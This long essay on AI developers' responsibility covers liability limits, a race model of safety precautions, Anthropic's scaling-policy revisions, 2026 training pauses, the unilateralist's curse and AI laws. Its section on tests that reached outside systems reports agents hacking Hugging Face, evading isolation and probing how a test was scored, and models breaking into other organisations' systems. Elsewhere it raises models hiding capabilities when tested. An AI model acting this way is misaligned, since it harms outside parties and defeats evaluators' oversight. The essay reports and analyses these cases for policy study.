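Making companies pay for harm to outsiders would correct part of this, but they can pay only as much as they own. In an invented example, a developer worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing other people $5 trillion.

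| What the developer would have to pay after an accident | Average cost to the developer | Does early release pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Yes |
| Everything it owns ($1 trillion) | $1 billion | Yes |
| The full damage ($5 trillion) | $5 billion | No |

The third row is impossible because the developer doesn't have $5 trillion. Even if a court could take everything the developer owned, the developer would still have a reason to release the model early. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap by charging the company before any accident, but insurers also have limited money, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in setting a price.

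Ordinary liability can therefore deal with many harms from AI, including some very large ones, but the threat of having to pay damages is the weakest deterrent for the disasters that people fear most from AGI. Someone who takes those disasters seriously needs rules that apply before the harm, even if they otherwise trust the market. Czerniawski prefers to let each company set its own pace. "If Amodei wants to slow down, he can," he writes, but he thinks everyone else should keep building.

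## What one company's restraint changes

How strong Anthropic's duty to hold back is depends on what its rivals would do if it slowed down, as Czerniawski would allow. The duty would be weak if they passed Anthropic, since the public might then be no safer, and strong if they slowed down too or copied its precautions. A game theory model gives some idea of what to expect, and several companies held back in 2026 in ways that partly test the model.

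### A model of the race

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If a team with a safety level of 0.7 wins, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

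A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, only the top two matter, and the leader chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

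safety = lead ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader took more care than that, the runner-up would have reason to cut corners to overtake it.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose the same level, again up to 1:

safety = range of possible capabilities ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

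The table shows the average risk of disaster when the range is 1. At that range, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as the strongest possible team gains from its skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. The three researchers were surprised to find that it also becomes more dangerous when teams know how they compare with one another. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The danger falls when skill counts for more than risk-taking.

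### If the leader refuses to cut corners

In the same model, suppose there are two teams, each with an enmity of 0.5, and the leader announces that it will take every precaution. The runner-up believes this and drops just enough precautions to overtake.

| Size of the lead | Risk if the leader defends its lead | Risk if the leader takes every precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 30% |
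| 0.4 | 20% | 40% |

When the race is close, a leader that shows restraint loses, but everyone is much safer because the two teams no longer push each other towards dropping all precautions. With a lead of 0.1, even the leader prefers this loss to winning with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, restraint makes things worse, since the leader could have won while taking most precautions. The real race is close, which favours restraint, but only if the rival is not so careless that it takes more risk than it needs to.

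The result also depends on the runner-up believing the announcement. A promise that a company can quietly drop would not have the same effect.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had won. If, to use invented figures, two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75 per cent. If one stops, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and people are safer unless the other company's risk then almost doubles. The replaceability argument is therefore weaker for accidents than for the question of who builds AGI first.

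The teams also choose only once, so they can't copy one another's methods or wait to see what a rival does. Amodei's hopes for a race to the top depend on developers being able to do both.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has been revising its answer to this problem since 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. A footnote added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

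Anthropic's policy originally allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version widened it, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the American government to act. Yet as late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which many readers took for an unconditional promise.

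Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as having security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model.

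Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an accompanying post: the US government had become less interested in safety rules, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and test results had proved hard to interpret. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either.

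Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thought the old policy might have required Anthropic to pause alone for years. If it did so while the evidence was still unclear, he expected outsiders to think it was crying wolf. He can imagine a time when pausing alone to "sound the alarm" would be Anthropic's best option, but he didn't want the company to commit to that in advance. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made such a commitment.

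Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They worry that this makes dangerous releases more likely, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a real pause would have been a more convincing warning than any published report. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, was harsher, saying in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

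Anthropic changed the promise before it reached the levels at which keeping it would have required a major sacrifice. The episode is good evidence that such promises are fragile, but it doesn't show how rivals would have responded to a long pause.

### The appendix on competitors

By version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contained three commitments that depend on its rivals:

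- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will match or exceed their level of protection and delay until it can.
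- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The standard is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The first two commitments don't apply to weaker models, even ones that could help someone make a biological weapon.

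Even above that standard, the first two commitments leave a large gap. In a close race with one careless competitor, Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither commitment requires a delay. A close race is also the most likely case, with OpenAI and Anthropic level on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. The race model suggests that a leader's restraint could do the most good in a close race.

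Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to be sure which case applies. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and it must publish an analysis of the competition. These requirements are a real constraint, although the 2023 footnote had ruled the argument out. The appendix leaves Anthropic free to do more, and since April 2026 the company has stated that it may pause in other cases too.

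### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework included a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. In it, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them.

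OpenAI's exception is the most precise of the three because it requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the company it is reacting to. But two companies couldn't both use this exception, because each would have to be stricter than the other. Google's wording lets a company wait for others to adopt a safeguard, and if every company waits, none will adopt it, even if all of them would like to.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to go much further. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the race model, this would remove a team and reduce enmity, and both changes should make the race safer.

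OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets this condition. The condition might already be met if OpenAI accepted Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027 and considered Anthropic careful enough. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI, and two companies at the same stage can both claim to be first. It is unclear whether OpenAI would still honour the promise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. Anthropic said the same week that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

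### The pauses and delays of 2026

The first pauses in training followed accidents. OpenAI paused some of its advanced training over the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

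Security was clearly the main reason both companies stopped some work. Neither has shown how much progress it lost, and because they stopped within the same few months, neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. The timing suggests that one followed the other, but each had just had an alarming incident of its own and might have paused anyway. Other rivals were less affected. In September, Outlook India reported that Google's leaders were still stressing the need to stay at the frontier and that xAI was spending heavily on infrastructure.

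Holding back a finished model is a different kind of restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public, so concern about misuse is the most likely motive. If he is right about the lead, no other delay that year sacrificed as much. His estimate is hard to check, because nobody knows how quickly rivals would have caught up if Anthropic had released the model sooner.

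OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed a Muse model. It is hard to tell whether conscience or commercial interest drove such decisions, since a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. Shelving one version didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long; Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Delaying a release also doesn't reduce the risks of using a model inside the company. Delay can matter more for Meta than for other developers if Meta plans to publish the model's weights.

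### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not reacting to an incident. This is the best test so far of one company holding back alone, because Anthropic did not make the delay depend on its rivals.

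The company has used the time to tighten security and work on alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Separately, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that would make later models more capable.

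Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that gap. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week pause loses about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have the year before. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing with smaller experiments, which will make up part of the loss.

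A financial cost is harder to find. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products it could sell, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

Tech Trenches also asks how any outsider could know that the delay happened, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale in October, and said the reason was to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so even this critic believes that something was delayed. The earlier disclosure suggests that security was a large part of the motive. The weights are also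 the company's most valuable property, so it would have had some reason to protect them even without concern for the public. Campaigners and its own staff were also putting pressure on the company.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They asked every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence if the alternative was losing control of it, but they set no threshold or timetable, and OpenAI did not respond with a delay of its own. Anthropic's delay was due to last until at least January, so in early December it was too soon to say whether rivals would use the time to pull ahead.

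### What rivals did copy

Rivals have been much quicker to copy practices that don't slow them down. Since Anthropic published the first safety framework, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks for their own rules. Some developers also introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological misuse.

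Anthropic was only partly responsible for this. It had based its first policy on an idea from ARC Evals (now METR), and Karnofsky had worked with that group to promote the idea. Governments were drafting similar proposals at the time. Other companies might therefore have published frameworks without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, are a clearer case of one company's example leading a major rival to follow. When Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, Altman promised almost at once that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right" but offered no policy, and Google DeepMind did not endorse a slowdown. Amodei mentions that the White House then recommended similar steps to the whole industry in an accord with the leading companies. Keeping the promise has proved harder, and Mowshowitz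 reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

This pattern fits the race model fairly well. A company can adopt a framework or an evaluator without slowing down much or falling behind. A delay sets it back much more, and no rival has clearly copied one. Anthropic's example is therefore good evidence that a company can spread precautions that slow development little, and that it has a duty to develop and share them. There is much less evidence that it can slow its rivals by slowing itself.

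### A record that would settle it

Outsiders would need to know the companies' plans before a delay to learn whether one company's delay changes its rivals' behaviour. The company could tell an independent body when it planned to start training, how large the run would be and which safeguards it was waiting for, and let that body check its computing records afterwards. Rivals would have to provide the same information, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they had sped up, slowed down or kept to their original plans.

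A leader might then wait three months for better protection against theft. If a rival passes it and trains a more capable model with weaker safeguards than the leader had planned, the delay has probably made things worse. If the rival adopts the same protection before its next training run, the delay has done more good than the leader could have done alone. If the rival changes nothing, the leader has still avoided the danger from its own model for three months but has lost some of its lead.

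One such case wouldn't be enough, because a single scare can make several companies pause at once, as may have happened in the summer of 2026. The most useful cases would be delays by different companies, with leads of different sizes, when there had been no recent accident. Anthropic's present delay could be the first, if its evaluators confirm the dates and its competitors publish theirs.

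## Whether one company can judge the risk for everyone

In November 2025, Amodei told CBS that he disliked leaving the big decisions about AI to a few companies and a few people (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026). In the same interview, Anderson Cooper asked him, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", and he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

A company in that position could judge the risk wrongly, or it could judge the risk well and still have no right to decide. Better evidence can help it correct its mistakes but can't give it that right, just as the engineers' knowledge of the dam didn't entitle them to decide for the town.

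CBS News quotes Amodei as saying of Anthropic's approach, "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can". When several companies can each act alone, even honest mistakes make harmful acts too likely, though doing their best might be good enough if one honest company were making one decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone. The most optimistic nation has in effect decided for the other nineteen, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high.

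The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several parties can act alone, harmful acts become too likely, even if every party wants only what is best for everyone. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

In 1859, Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, brought wild rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Joseph Rotblat faced a harder choice in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell no one, and other physicists may have kept quiet for the same reason. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project, but they don't claim he was wrong to do it.

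### A worked example

Suppose five developers could each build the same AI system, which would do more harm than good and has a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent random error from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each builds the system if its own estimate is above 0.

A developer gets this wrong only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. It therefore has an 84 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is much lower:

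0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 42%

If five developers each independently have about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful system for a good one, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 58 per cent. With ten developers, the chance is 82 per cent. In general, if each of N parties independently has a chance p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

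If three of the five had to agree before anyone could build, at least three would have to make the same mistake at once. The chance of that is about 3 per cent.

The curse also applies when any developer can veto a system. Suppose the system is good, with a value of +1, and each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. There is then a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the other four support.

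| Rule for five developers | Chance that they build a harmful system | Chance that they fail to build a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may build | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Any one may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote keeps both mistakes rare, but they may not be equally bad. Developers who wrongly block a good system can reconsider a year later, although some people may suffer from the delay. If they wrongly allow a system that kills everyone, the mistake can't be undone. Someone who gives that difference enough weight might prefer a veto, even though it would block many good systems.

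The model assumes that the system has the same value whoever builds it. A careful developer would disagree, because its case for building AGI is that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Each developer then has to estimate whether the world is better off if it takes part, and the one that most overestimates its own care is the most likely to go ahead.

### When developers make the same mistakes

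Real developers' errors aren't independent, because their researchers read the same papers, move between the same companies and use similar tests. The table shows how this affects the chance that the five developers build the harmful system. "Half shared" means that half of the variance in their errors comes from a common source.

| Developers' errors | If any one may build | If three must agree |
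|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Half shared | 41% | 11% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because five developers who always make the same mistake act like a single developer. Shared errors also make a vote less useful. If five companies agree that a system is safe, their agreement is much weaker evidence when they all relied on the same flawed test than when they reached that view separately.

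### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

Developers could start by sharing their data and reasoning. This would correct some mistakes, but well-informed people often still disagree, and some information is too dangerous to share.

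A developer could also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes the most difference when it is the only one in favour, so it should ask how likely it is to be right if everyone else has judged the act harmful. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, each member of a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1, not 0. If all five developers in the worked example followed that stricter rule, the chance that any of them built the harmful system would fall from 58 to 11 per cent, but it would fall only to 51 per cent if just one of them did.

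A developer that still disagrees with the others could keep its opinion but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The developer could follow existing laws or customs, ask for a majority vote or, if no vote is possible, act only if it thinks most of the others would vote in favour. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists paused their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed under guidelines agreed at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

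National laws can't remove the curse when the parties are in different countries. If each government decides what its own companies may build, the most permissive government may end up deciding for everyone.

### When conformity does harm

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might have been worse off if people had always followed their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should name the specific harm it would do.

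Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the race model, points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that society already catches many individual mistakes. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little damage by recommending it, because long trials will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where such protection is missing: when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak and when a technology is new. He wrote that future AI would meet all three conditions. Regulation has grown since 2016, but the other two conditions still hold.

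The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. If only organisations that can build AGI vote, those that considered it too dangerous to attempt are left out, which gives optimists an advantage. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and discuss giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. For AGI, that means asking eight billion people, whose consent would be difficult to obtain.

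### What the companies stand to gain

The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but developers also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, more than any company before it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders together own about 10 per cent, which was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns almost as much, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), so one leading developer profits when another does well.

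Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports. But a company can disclose a risk and still find it hard to stop development. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* found that one equipment lease in the filing commits Anthropic to about $125 billion in rent over five years, whether or not its next model is safe to train.

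OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had hoped to raise $30 billion or more that autumn but lowered its target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links the change in mood partly to fears that new obstacles to building data centres would follow the American midterm elections. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to keep showing progress. xAI has outside investors too. The Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into it in February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and its parent, SpaceX, listed on the stock market in June.

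None of this shows that company leaders are lying about the risk. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that needing to satisfy investors doesn't stop Amodei from caring about other things. But people inside these companies do feel the pressure. Rogelberg reported that in February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions".

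Some critics think money gives developers a reason to exaggerate the danger. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that Amodei conveniently favours the kind of regulation his company can afford. LeCun accused supporters of such rules of scaring legislators so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". A company could be biased towards overstating the danger of AI in general and also towards understating the danger of its own next model.

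Even a modest bias towards building makes a harmful decision much more likely. Suppose each of the five developers overrates the harmful system by 0.5 on average. Each is then wrong 31 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one builds it rises from 58 to 84 per cent, and the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3 to 17 per cent. Voting corrects random errors much better than errors in the same direction, so a panel of developers alone would be a poor safeguard against their common financial interest.

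### Compton's calculation

The physicists of the Manhattan Project also had to judge a risk to everyone. According to Nautilus, Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the oceans or the air, which could turn the atmosphere into a fireball. Compton later said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance.

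Compton is supposed to have approved the first test, in July 1945, only because the probability of igniting the atmosphere was below a certain figure, but accounts of that figure differ. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, citing an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces a figure of three in a million to the same interview. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper co-written by Max Tegmark, gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. The physicist Hans Bethe rejected the idea of a probability, writing that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible".

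Häggström accepts that a nuclear bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but argues that the people in charge in 1945 did not know this. Three physicists had studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and said the risks needed more research, but released it anyway.

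The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark asked AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before releasing superintelligence. He calls the result the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of such a system. PC Gamer quotes him saying that it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He wanted several companies to agree on a method, which he thought would create political pressure to use it. He calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

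That estimate has a weaker basis than the physicists' work, which drew on an established theory of nuclear reactions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses a model of weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. It presents its results as a way to estimate the risk once researchers have tested the model in more realistic settings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that no scientific method yet exists for calculating the odds that AI will kill everyone. Estimates range from well below 1 per cent, by LeCun, to at least 99 per cent, by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

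Armstrong expected this kind of disagreement about rare disasters, because people have little data and must rely on models. He warned that such disagreement makes the curse worse. In the worked example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the chance that at least one developer builds the harmful system from 58 to 84 per cent. A common method for estimating risk would help even if its answers were rough, because outsiders could see which assumption made one company's estimate lower than another's.

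### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, models being tested reached real systems outside the companies testing them. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

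At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of which had taken place about three months before, in April. Amodei describes the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as less severe than OpenAI's. He may be right, but he is judging his own company's accidents. He also urges every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

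In these incidents, both companies misjudged whether a model could get out of a test, which is a much narrower question than whether AGI would be safe. In OpenAI's case, the victim also noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The outside investigators added a good deal, although they must have relied on records that only OpenAI held. The incidents didn't cause a catastrophe, and they don't show how likely one is.

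### Using AGI to seize power

A company could also understand the risks well and still use AGI to make itself, or its leader, too powerful for anyone to control. The unilateralist's curse concerns honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover this danger, and better judgement might even help such a company succeed.

Anyone who tries to take over a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did most of their work, a company attempting a takeover would need far fewer willing people. Someone like Jacob Coxon could still resign and speak out, but his departure would slow the company less. This argument is about what AGI could make possible and is not evidence that any developer plans a takeover.

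Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei concedes AI tends to concentrate power. Amodei thinks this happens because models improve as developers spend more resources on them. He also thinks publishing a model's weights mostly shifts power to whoever has the most computing capacity. If so, Zuckerberg's plan to spread advanced AI widely would be less likely to prevent a takeover than he hopes. Amodei prefers rules that limit the power of frontier companies, including his own.

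Cooperation between developers could add to this danger. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a hypothetical cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could break it up by leaving. Society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to work together. AI companies that learned to make joint decisions about safety might likewise use that ability to resist laws or keep out competitors, so the public would need to know what they had agreed.

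### What insiders know

Developers can reply that they know their own systems better than anyone else does. They have seen the training data, the failed tests and the unreleased early versions. Outsiders without this information could easily ban something useful or approve something dangerous.

The value of this knowledge depends on how many insiders can act alone. Suppose the five developers' errors are only half as large as in the original example. Each then has about a 2 per cent chance of wrongly building the harmful system, but the chance that at least one does so is 11 per cent. If five outsiders with errors twice as large as the developers' decided by majority vote, the chance that they approved the system would be 3 per cent, which is slightly worse than one developer deciding alone but much better than five acting separately.

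Insiders also know less than they may appear to. Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and notes that users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. A company also doesn't learn from building a model how much danger other people would accept in return for a new cure.

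Some information is hard to share safely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air. Asking the public to vote on whether to publish the method would reveal it. The scientists could instead imagine that other people knew the method and consider whether a majority would want it published. A developer could do the same, but it might too easily assume that the majority would agree with it. It would be safer to show the dangerous details to a few trusted outsiders with no financial interest in the decision. Most test results and incident reports can be made public without much danger, and a company that keeps them secret can't fairly complain that outsiders know too little to judge.

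## How the law divides responsibility among developers

Since 2025, European and American laws have required developers to disclose some information they used to keep private. Under these laws, a company must test a model or publish its safety plans whether or not the model has harmed anyone. The older legal approach is to make a company pay for harm it has already caused.

The law can impose duties on developers in advance or make them pay for harm afterwards, and the two methods can hold different companies responsible. With duties in advance, a form of forward-looking responsibility, legislators decide which companies must act, usually based on size. A company that skips a required test breaks the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. With payment afterwards, a court decides who caused a particular harm and usually who was careless, so a ten-person start-up can owe millions while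 the largest developer owes nothing.

### Who has duties in advance

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), regulators presume this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its abilities and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have access to it.

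Three American states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three reserve most duties for a "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI can't stay under the revenue threshold by excluding SpaceX's.

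| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
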